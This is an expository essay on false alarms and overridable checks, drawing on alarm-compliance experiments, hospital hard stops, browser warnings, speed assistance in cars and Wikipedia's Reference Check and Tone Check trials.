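Measuring fear and behaviour separately is useful because people can stop being frightened by a warning and still take precautions. Most volunteers who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz added time pressure in a later experiment to try to separate the two reactions. A threatened shock is a poor model of most flags, though, because the person has little to inspect.

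In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students did tasks on a computer while receiving alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. More urgent alarms and a harder main task changed the response rates only modestly. The published version is Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

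Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a mistake. Suppose an alarm is true 25% of the time, both kinds of error are equally bad, and nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Matching is therefore a poor response to the odds, but the students hadn't lost all trust in the alarm, since they kept answering it even though it was usually wrong.

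A group can also appear to be matching on average when few of its members are. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of containers. The alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system made each kind of error.

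In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms had a precision of 10% answered about 16% of them, and those whose alarms had a precision of 70% or 90% answered almost all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered every one. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so when precision was below 50%, participants maximized their score by ignoring every alarm, even though this behavior looks like the cry-wolf effect.

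The second experiment let 80 new participants inspect a container before deciding. Each inspection took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. Almost everyone with low-precision alarms now checked them. Even at 10% precision, nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms, and participants made the right decision on 98% of them. This is hard to explain with a simple account of learned distrust, because the alarms were just as unreliable as before and people still investigated them.

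Participants even checked more than the odds justified. At 10% precision, checking an alarm earned an average of 0.4 points more than ignoring it, but spending those eight seconds on arithmetic would have earned about one point, judging by how fast participants completed orders. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than to risk missing a real problem, even when the penalties are equal.

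A third experiment, with 60 people, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, with little effect. The fourth gave another 60 people an additional task to do at the same time, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. At 10% precision, participants ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response. So a high workload seems most harmful when precision is also very low, which may explain why Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload alone.

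These experiments were short sessions with students, and a doctor who has seen thousands of bad alerts may be less patient. But they give designers a reason to show the evidence for a flag next to it. If a forum highlights the flagged sentence and quotes the relevant rule, users can check the flag in a few seconds, whereas if it says only that a comment may break the rules, they have to guess why.

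### Compliance and reliance

False alarms might also affect what people do when no flag appears. Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two parts, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is following a flag's instruction, and reliance is taking the absence of a flag to mean that all is well.

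For someone who weighs the evidence correctly, compliance and reliance should be independent. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often silence is right. In the worked example from the previous section, a sensible user would doubt the flags, because only 15.4% of them are correct, but would trust the detector's silence, because only 10 of the 9,415 actions it doesn't flag break the rule.

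In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people manage this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely in 32 trials. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two imperfect alarms were each right in 60% of trials.

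The false alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for the same failures with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, so they were mostly double-checking alarms rather than ignoring them. They also agreed with 35% of the false ones. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance.

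The false alarms seem to have reduced reliance too. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet before any alarm, they kept the cursor on target less well than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms also drew those pilots' attention towards the raw readings.

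The students may have looked at the gauge early simply because they expected an alarm within seconds and expected to have to check it. The false-alarm system sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial began. Dixon and colleagues object that such preparation should have made responses faster, but they were slower. The slower responses count against this explanation but don't rule it out, because a glance at a confusing gauge may not help much a few seconds later.

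Other experiments had different results for reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms affected it. In their first experiment, participants left containers alone when the system was silent, as long as silence was right at least 86% of the time. They did so whether 10% or 50% of the alarms were true. The researchers caution that they hadn't designed the experiments to detect such an effect. Wickens and Colcombe's result also differs from the gauge experiment's, because their pilots performed better with the joystick when there were more false alarms. The difference may be due to the alarm's precision, which was 72% in their study and 56% in the gauge experiment.

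The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduce reliance. For rule enforcement, some loss of reliance might even be welcome, because a forum user who doesn't assume a post is allowed when no warning appears is more likely to read the rules.

### Air traffic control

False alarms do not always make people ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five control centres, and 47% were false. Centres with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert appeared.

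With only five centres, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its result fits the chemical plant experiments. Controllers are already watching the aircraft, so they can judge an alert quickly, and they have strong reasons not to miss a true one. The alerts were also true about half the time, much more often than in many hospital systems.

Precision can be far lower in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it can't show that they were right to ignore the alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system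 over 11 months and classified 313 as false. At that precision, a controller could go months without seeing a true alert. According to the study, controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that use the same sound.

### Removing alerts

Staff who can't get poor alarms fixed sometimes remove them on their own. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that monitor patients continuously, found 48 studies that looked at alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

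Hospitals can also retire bad alerts centrally. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The drop may not mean that pharmacists paid more attention, because removing alerts they always overrode would lower the rate by itself. If they originally accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86% with no change in attention. To find out whether attention improved, a hospital would need to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change, and preferably have someone judge which of those alerts deserved a response.

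Repeated alerts are the easiest to cut. In the New York clinics, about a third of the drug alerts a typical clinician received were repeats for the same patient within a year. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. For reminders the figure was 87.9%, so a hospital that suppressed all such repeats would lose the responses clinicians gave to about one in eight of them.

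A wiki or forum needs a safeguard if it stops flagging something once a user has overridden the warning, because vandals could use overrides to turn off warnings. The site could wait until a reviewer agrees with the override before it stops flagging the same thing for that user. A newcomer who writes about ships with names in capitals would then stop getting that false alarm, while vandals would still get warnings.

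## How the override step is built

Removing bad flags reduces how often people have to override, but designers also decide how much work each override takes. Users can override Wikipedia's blanking filter just by pressing the same button again. Other systems make users wait, give a reason or find a colleague who agrees. The table lists the main options, from the least effort to the most.

| To go ahead, the user must | Cost to an honest user | Whom it deters | Record it leaves |
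|---|---|---|---|
| Click once | A second or two | People who made a slip or didn't know the rule | The flag and the override |
| Wait | The whole delay, even if the flag is obviously wrong | People acting in haste | The same |
| Choose a reason from a list | A few seconds, or longer if no reason fits | People who don't want to give a false reason | A category that is easy to count but may be untrue |
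| Type a reason | Up to a minute | The same people, and anyone who dislikes typing | An explanation in the user's own words, or gibberish |
| Get a second person's consent | Minutes to days, plus the other person's time | Most people who expect a refusal | Two names and a decision made before the action |
| Stop, because no override exists | The whole action | Everyone who can't find a way around the check | Only the attempt |

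Innocent users have to complete the same steps as violators, and when precision is low they far outnumber them. In the earlier worked example, the detector produced 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. Violators complied 70% of the time and innocent users 20%, and a violation did 10 units of harm, compared with 1 for a wrongly stopped action. Suppose an extra step raises compliance to 80% among violators and 25% among innocent users. It stops nine more violations, which prevents 90 units of harm, and about 25 more innocent actions, which adds 25 units. Another 371 innocent users complete the step and go ahead. The step is worth adding if completing it does each of them less than about 0.18 units of harm. If it raised compliance by ten points in both groups, the limit would fall to about 0.12.

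A click is well below either limit, and a call to a busy colleague is probably above both. This calculation leaves out the value of the record. If a person reviews overrides later, a better record may be the main reason to ask for more than a click.

### Clicks and delays in web browsers

Browsers warn people about sites that distribute malicious software and about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away passwords. They also show a warning when they can't verify a site's certificate, a file that proves the site's identity. A bad certificate can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, or just that the site's owner set it up badly.

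In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded 25.4 million malware, phishing and certificate warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users overrode 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome; 9.1% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome; and 33.0% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, so nearly everyone who overrode one was taking a real risk. Many certificate warnings were false, and Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which.

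Extra clicks seem to have had little effect on whether users overrode browser warnings. Overriding a malware or phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users overrode them more often. Overriding Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, but about 85% of the users who reached the last dialog completed the override. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as they have to.

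The browsers differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weak evidence about clicks. Chrome users could not override 20% of certificate warnings, including those for Google and PayPal, compared with only 1% in Firefox. If Chrome users would always have obeyed those warnings, this accounts for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so the same behaviour could produce different override rates in the two browsers. Someone who left one suspect site and visited another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox, which showed one warning per site, and 90% in Chrome, which showed one on every visit.

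A forced five-second delay would last longer than most Chrome users take to respond to a certificate warning. Of those who overrode the warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who left were slower, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. The delay would give hasty users time to read the warning, though they might spend it looking at something else. Someone who sees one warning a month would lose little time, but a doctor who gets fifty alerts a day would lose more than four minutes daily. There is much less evidence about delays than about clicks.

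Google later ran controlled experiments on Chrome's certificate warning, in which Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested images, extra steps and visual style in six versions. When Chrome showed a version of Firefox's warning, compliance rose from about 30% to 44%, so the design explained roughly a third to a half of the difference between the browsers.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) then tested a full redesign. The button for leaving the site became bright blue, and the link for continuing became plain grey text that users could see only after clicking "Advanced". The redesign also replaced the technical wording with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. Users complied with 30.9% of the old warnings. The new wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%, but the new wording and layout together raised it to 58.3%.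 After Google released the redesign in 2014, compliance among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the change.

People did not understand the new warning much better. In a survey with two possible answers, 49% of those who saw the new text knew that ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email, compared with 38% for the old text. Guessing would give 50%. The layout persuaded people to stop without helping them judge whether the warning was right, so it probably also stopped people when the warning was false. That may be acceptable for a browser, where people can usually visit another site instead, but on a forum the same design would make more people delete comments that broke no rule.

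Hiding the override can also make people think there isn't one. Felt and colleagues found no complaints from users who couldn't find the link, but people who had switched browsers might not have complained. In an earlier laboratory study they cite, some participants asked to change browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past.

### What people give as reasons

Asking users why they are overriding a rule is supposed to make them think and to help a reviewer later. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined what doctors do when they have to give a reason. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and offered a drug order that was already ticked. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it until the next visit, or override it and choose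 a reason.

Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (about 60%). In 650 of those overrides, they chose one of three promises: to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart, or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. Some support comes from the orders doctors placed, often outside the alert. Those who got the alert placed orders in line with its advice more often than those who didn't (49.9% compared with 34.6%). But these promises are also the easiest answers for someone who just wants to close the window, and the study doesn't report how often doctors kept them.

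The 98 typed comments were more informative, though one was just "x". "Angioedema to ACE!" meant the recommended type of drug had caused dangerous swelling in that patient. "Does not have CKD" disputed the diagnosis of kidney disease that the alert depended on. One doctor wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early", and another demanded an end to alerts "that stops me from starting a visit". The list had no option for bad timing, so without typed comments the designers could have missed the problem.

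Doctors could also postpone an alert without giving a justification. They postponed 14.6% of alerts, sometimes at several visits in a row. Some also appear to have accepted orders by mistake. In four cases, a patient later told the doctor about a drug the doctor had apparently ordered in error. That is a small number, but when people have to respond before they can continue working, some will comply by accident.

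Users can also give as their reason that the flag is wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined this option in the intensive care units of a large American hospital. Staff could override without explanation or choose one of six reasons, and they chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these against the patients' charts and judged 61 (66%) appropriate, including 40 of 48 for allergy alerts and 21 of 30 for dose alerts. They judged none of the 15 for drug interactions appropriate, and in each of those cases the warning was accurate and the patient was at risk.

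Even the appropriate overrides didn't always have the right label. In 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and the list had a separate option for that. Only five involved software that had matched the wrong ingredient. The label therefore helped the hospital find alerts worth examining, but the hospital couldn't safely have switched off every alert that someone called inaccurate. Staff also corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care.

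Requiring people to type a reason does not ensure that it will be honest or useful. In the Saudi hospitals described earlier, most typed explanations were meaningless strings. Hospital software also often hides override reasons from other users, which gives doctors little incentive to write them carefully. Typed reasons are probably most useful where flags are rare and a reviewer will read the answers. For frequent flags, a single button for reporting a mistaken flag, with an optional box for details, might work better. Reviewers could check a sample of the reports, including some from people who use the button unusually often.

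### When hospitals use hard stops

Hospitals call their strictest alerts "hard stops", but researchers use the term in different ways. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, use it for an alert that prevents the action or requires significant effort to continue, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that requires a response. Samal and colleagues call their alert a hard stop even though a doctor could dismiss it by choosing a reason, without anyone else's involvement.

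The best-known test of something close to a hard block is a randomized trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes it in detail. The trial assigned almost 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. In one, the software refused to process orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin. In the other, pharmacists phoned to warn about the combination, as they had before the trial.

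According to the alert, the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians had to phone the pharmacy for an exception, unless they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In that case they could enter the reason in the alert window, and they did so only seven times.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had set off the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 times (13.5%) that a control-group clinician would have seen one. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, so Strom and Schinnar's phrase "88% less likely" overstates the effect.

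The outcome measure may also miss some compliance. The alert instructed anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and stated that the warfarin order would then go through. A clinician who did this promptly and reordered warfarin could have counted as a failure. Desirable responses were most common in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

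The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end, because the alert had contributed to problems in the treatment of four of the 52 patients it involved. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

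The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that this would require checking how many patients who received both drugs suffered from the interaction. The trial also doesn't show that a hard block works better than an alert clinicians can dismiss, because the control group got phone calls instead. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a companion trial, tested a weaker alert for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it but could still go ahead, and it reduced joint prescribing no more than a standard passive alert did. The two trials involved different drugs, but together they suggest that having to phone someone matters more than having to respond to an alert.

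Powers and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Only four studies compared hard stops with "soft stops", which let a clinician continue after entering a reason. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, both kinds worked better than no alert, with no difference between them. One of the four found that hard stops saved money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests, but none compared how often patients came to harm.

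This is reasonable evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do, but there is little evidence that hard stops are safer. Some of the hard stops in the review were only required fields in a form, which are much less severe than the warfarin alert.

Clinicians sometimes found ways around hard stops. Of the ten studies that reported on users' experiences, three found poor acceptance. In one, staff avoided a note template that required them to state the purpose of chemotherapy, and the hard stop didn't lead them to record it more often. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records. A workaround can be worse than an override, because the record then looks as if the person followed the rule. ISMP's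 *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), guidance from a medication safety organization, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

### Cars that warn about speeding

Intelligent speed assistance is an overridable check that many people now encounter every day. The European Union has required it in all new vehicles since July 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). The car works out the speed limit from cameras, map data or both. Brake, a road safety charity, describes one version that warns the driver with a sound or a visual signal and another that reduces engine power until the car is back at the limit. EU law requires that drivers be able to override the system, but drivers who do so must still obey the speed limit.

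Drivers can also switch the system off. A driver who overrides a false warning on one road will still get a correct one on the next, but switching the system off stops all warnings. The override rate then can't show how often drivers would have ignored them.

Which?, a British consumer organization, surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of people with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time. Most of that group felt they didn't need it. Britain hasn't adopted the EU requirement, but most cars sold there use the same software. The system can misread signs on parallel roads, and one driver said her car had reported a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. An error like that could let a driver go far above the real limit without a warning.

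Other surveys found much lower rates. In Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, 10.9% of respondents said they had switched speed assistance off. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 500 German truck drivers turned it off, compared with 56% for lane-keeping assistance. British drivers switched off the two systems at similar rates (46% and 42%), so the German gap is hard to explain by lane keeping's ability to turn the wheel, even though a steering mistake is more alarming than an unnecessary beep. The surveys covered different drivers and asked different questions, and none measured how often people overrode individual warnings.

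Poor training may also contribute. About 32% of the German drivers had not been taught how to use their assistance systems, and 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

Hyundai told Which? that drivers can deactivate its assistance systems each time they start the car. Because drivers must switch a system off again on every trip, one moment of annoyance doesn't disable it for good, but a driver whose car misreads the same sign every morning has to choose between a daily false alarm and no warnings. A compromise, similar to Firefox's approach to certificates, would be to save an override for one stretch of road and keep warning the driver everywhere else. The exception would need to expire after a while, since speed limits change and some drivers would use it to silence correct warnings.

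### When a hard block is the better choice

A hard block makes the most sense when a violation would cause severe, irreversible harm, because later review would come too late. Later review can work for an insulting post, which a moderator can still remove an hour after it appears, but not for a fatal dose that a patient has already taken.

A block with no override needs high precision, because people who are blocked by mistake can't get past it. For example, browsers show an error page with no override when they detect an attack with certainty. Chrome also blocked access when certificate checks failed for some sites that held valuable private data. Well-run sites of that kind rarely have faulty certificates, so a failed check there is much more likely to mean an attack.

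The block also needs a fast route to an exception. In the worked example, where a violation does ten times as much harm as a wrongful stop, a hard block is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above about 9%. If exceptions take so long that a wrongful stop is half as harmful as a violation, the threshold rises to about 33%, and to 50% if the two are equally harmful. A detector could be accurate enough to justify a block when a pharmacist answers within two minutes but not when the patient has to wait until Monday.

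Providing an exception route isn't enough. Clinicians in the warfarin trial could phone the pharmacy, but four patients still had problems with their treatment. Before introducing a block, designers should measure how long exceptions take at night and at weekends, and how many people give up without asking. They can also make someone other than the user responsible for starting the conversation. According to Penn Medicine, the two hospitals used a system after the trial in which an order for both drugs prompted a pharmacist to call and discuss whether to change the prescription.

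## Whether people follow checks they can dismiss

People can dismiss most website checks with a click or two, so the checks may not change what people do. Wikipedia's volunteers counted the people who stopped after a flag from the blanking filter in 2009, but such counts only partly show a check's effect. A better method is to show the flag to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare what each group publishes.

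### Reference Check on English Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, tested Reference Check on the English edition from 8 November to 8 December 2025. Reference Check prompts new editors to add a missing source. The results appear in the Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*.

The analysis first compares edits that triggered the check with edits in the control group that would have triggered it. Among those that no other editor reverted (undid) within 48 hours, the share that included a new source on desktop computers was 68.2% with the check and 30.7% without it. On the mobile site, the shares were 48.9% and 2.8%.

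A second comparison covers all new text from the two groups, whether or not the check appeared. The share with a lasting new source rose from 56.3% to 68.3% overall, from 60.5% to 70.6% on desktop, and from 22.0% to 47.8% on mobile.

The effect looks smaller in the second comparison because many newcomers add a source without prompting. Their edits count in both groups, but the check never appears for them and so can't improve those edits. By a rough calculation, the two sets of figures are consistent if about a quarter of the lasting desktop edits and a little over half of the lasting mobile edits were of a kind that triggers the check. The overall figure is close to the desktop figure because about nine in ten edits were made on desktop computers.

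When the check was released, Wikipedia's Tech news (2026) reported that newcomers who saw it were about 2.2 times more likely to include a source on desktop and about 17.5 times more likely on mobile. The mobile figure is so large mainly because almost nobody on mobile added a source without the prompt. The newsletter left out the comparison across all new text, where the factors were about 1.2 on desktop and 2.2 on mobile. That comparison is the better guide to how much the site changes when the check is switched on, while the one the newsletter reported is the better guide to how people respond to the flag.

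In the control group, 30.7% of the desktop edits had a new source, even though the check applies to text without one. This is probably because one edit can add several passages, and a single unsourced passage can trigger the check. The measure counts an edit as a success if it contains at least one new source anywhere, so some of the 68.2% may have a source for one paragraph but not for the paragraph that the check was about.

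The Foundation originally planned to count an edit as a success if its author added a source or gave a reason for not adding one. Only people who saw the check could give a reason, so this measure would have automatically favoured the check. The analyst therefore focused on sources, which both groups could add.

### Lost edits and reverted edits

Some people gave up when they saw the check. On desktop, people published 87.6% of the edits that triggered it, compared with 94.0% of similar edits in the control group. On mobile, they published 69.4%, compared with 74.1% in the control group. Both differences are statistically significant.

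Giving up could also distort the main result. If people without sources abandoned their edits, the share of published edits with a source would rise even if nobody added one. The table therefore follows 100 attempts to publish text that triggers the check, or would have triggered it, from start to finish. Its figures are rounded and combine the Foundation's rates for completion, reverts and sources.

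| What happened to 100 attempts | Desktop, no check | Desktop, with check | Mobile, no check | Mobile, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted 48 hours, with a new source | 22 | 47 | 1 | 23 |
| Lasted 48 hours, without a new source | 49 | 22 | 41 | 24 |
| Reverted within 48 hours | 23 | 19 | 32 | 23 |
| Never published | 6 | 12 | 26 | 31 |

The check led people to add sources even though they could have dismissed it. On desktop, it resulted in about six fewer edits in every 100 attempts, but about 25 more lasting edits with a source, so abandoned edits can't explain the increase.

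The table also shows that the check had different effects on the two platforms. On mobile, the number of lasting edits of any kind rose from about 42 to 46, even though people published less, because other editors reverted much less of what they published. On desktop, the number of lasting edits fell from about 71 to 68, and the number of reverted edits fell by about four. The number of lasting edits alone therefore gives little reason to use the check on desktop. The case for it there depends on how much a source improves an edit that would have lasted anyway. On Wikipedia, a source probably improves such an edit a lot, since readers have no other way to verify what a stranger wrote.

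The evidence on reverts is weaker than the evidence on sources. The share of published edits that were reverted fell from 24.5% to 22.1% on desktop and from 43.6% to 33.3% on mobile, but under the most cautious of the Foundation's statistical models, the result could be due to chance. When the analyst adjusted for whether an edit had a new source, the mobile improvement shrank and was no longer statistically clear. The Foundation thinks this suggests that part of the improvement came from the added sources. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't assign sources at random, and people who take the trouble to find a source probably write better edits in other ways too.

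A revert is also an imperfect sign that an edit broke a rule. A hurried reviewer may leave an edit alone because it has a footnote, without opening the link to see whether the source supports the text. If newcomers responded to the check by adding whatever link they could find, the revert rate could fall without the articles becoming more reliable. The Foundation's plan covered part of this risk, since it would have halted the release if the share of edits with sources and the share of those edits that others reverted had both risen. But that safeguard depends on reviewers noticing the bad sources.

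The plan also set a low bar. The Foundation would have released the check even if it had not led people to add sources, as long as it did not disrupt their editing. That makes some sense for a tool that other Wikipedias already used. The check did work, and developers switched it on for newcomers to English Wikipedia on 10 February 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[config] Make Edit Check (references) available to Phase 3 wikis*.

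### The 2024 test and the dispute over lost edits

An earlier test, from February to April 2024, covered eleven other Wikipedias, including those in Arabic, French, Spanish and Swahili. According to *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, the share of new text with a lasting new source was 19% in the control group and 42.4% in the test group. These shares cover everyone in each group, whether or not the check appeared, so the comparable English figures are 56.3% and 68.3%.

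The increase was about twice as large in 2024 as on English Wikipedia, but English newcomers had less room to improve. The check closed 29% of the gap between the control group's share and 100% in 2024, and 27% on English Wikipedia. The Foundation collected the data differently in the two tests, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that English newcomers were about as willing to respond to the check as newcomers elsewhere, and that fewer of them needed it.

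In 2024, people published 8,255 edits after seeing the check, and only 3,269 of those edits contained a new source. By that count, about 60% overrode the check. In the control group, hardly anyone in the same position added a source, so the 40% who did were nearly all a gain. A check can therefore have a large effect even when most people override it, but seeing that effect requires a control group.

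Only 6.6% of contributors declined on the grounds that the new text needed no source, which was the least common reason given. So most people who declined were not disputing the flag. Many of them may have agreed that a source was desirable but not known how to find one, or not wanted to spend the time. Better help with finding sources might do more for this group than a more accurate detector. Among editors from Sub-Saharan Africa, whom the project was especially meant to help, only 1.7% said that no source was needed, and reviewers were 53% less likely to revert their edits when the check appeared.

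The check also led to some bad sourced edits. As a share of all new text, sourced edits that survived rose by 23.4 percentage points, and sourced edits that were reverted rose by about 5 points. Reviewers therefore had to revert roughly one additional sourced edit for every five additional ones that survived.

The 2024 test led to a dispute over lost edits. On mobile, the share of edit attempts that were published fell from 55.6% to 42.1% when the check appeared, a drop of 13.5 percentage points, or 24.3% of the original share. On desktop, the share fell by only 2.3 points. One critic objected on a Wikimedia mailing list that losing 24% of Wikipedia's saved edits to reduce the revert rate by 8.6% was not a good trade.

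The Foundation replied that the 24% applied only to attempts that reached the check, not to all saved edits. The test group published 3,468 mobile edits with new text, 12% fewer than the control group's 3,924, but 1,012 of them had a source, compared with 60 in the control group. The completion rate for all edits started on mobile or desktop did not change significantly, because most never reached the point where the check appears.

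The reply was right about the numbers. The critic compared a loss among people who saw the check with a gain averaged over everyone, including the many who never saw it. This made the trade-off look worse than it was. But the last part of the reply makes the loss look negligible by averaging it over every edit that anyone starts, though the same 456 edits are missing.

The counts amount to a gain of 952 sourced edits and a loss of 456 edits. If the edits were otherwise of the same quality, the trade was worthwhile if adding a source to an edit is worth at least about half as much as having the edit at all. Reviewers would have reverted some of the lost edits, and they did revert some of the sourced ones. People could reasonably disagree about how much a source is worth. Editors on a wiki with few contributors might want every edit they can get and add the sources later, while those on English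 Wikipedia, where volunteers already spend much of their time cleaning up after newcomers, might prefer fewer and better edits.

The critic could also have objected that a newcomer who gives up once may never return. The 2024 results are mildly reassuring, since contributors who saw the check and published were 16% more likely to come back in their second month and make an edit that nobody reverted. The increase was mostly on desktop, with no clear difference on mobile, where most of the lost edits were. The figure also leaves out the people the objection is about, those who saw the check and gave up.

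By late 2025 the mobile problem was much smaller, at least on English Wikipedia, where completion fell by about 6% on mobile and 7% on desktop. Both the software and the editors were different from those in 2024, so the figures don't show which caused the improvement.

### Checks on tone and pasted text

Software can easily detect whether text has a source. Tone Check, which the Foundation began testing in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias, deals with a vaguer rule. A language model checks newcomers' drafts for promotional or otherwise biased wording, and the software prompts the author to revise it.

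In the first two weeks, the test group published 1,377 edits with new text, and the check appeared in 125 of them, or about 9%. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators*, the author dismissed at least one flag in 57% of those 125 edits. This is not quite an override rate, because it would include an edit whose author rewrote three flagged sentences and kept a fourth, and it leaves out edits that were abandoned.

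Even so, reviewers reverted these edits less often than similar ones in the control group, by a relative 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile. People published 66.7% of the edits they attempted with the check, almost the same as the 68.3% without it. A prompt to reword a sentence seems to drive away fewer people than a prompt to find a source, perhaps because rewording takes less work.

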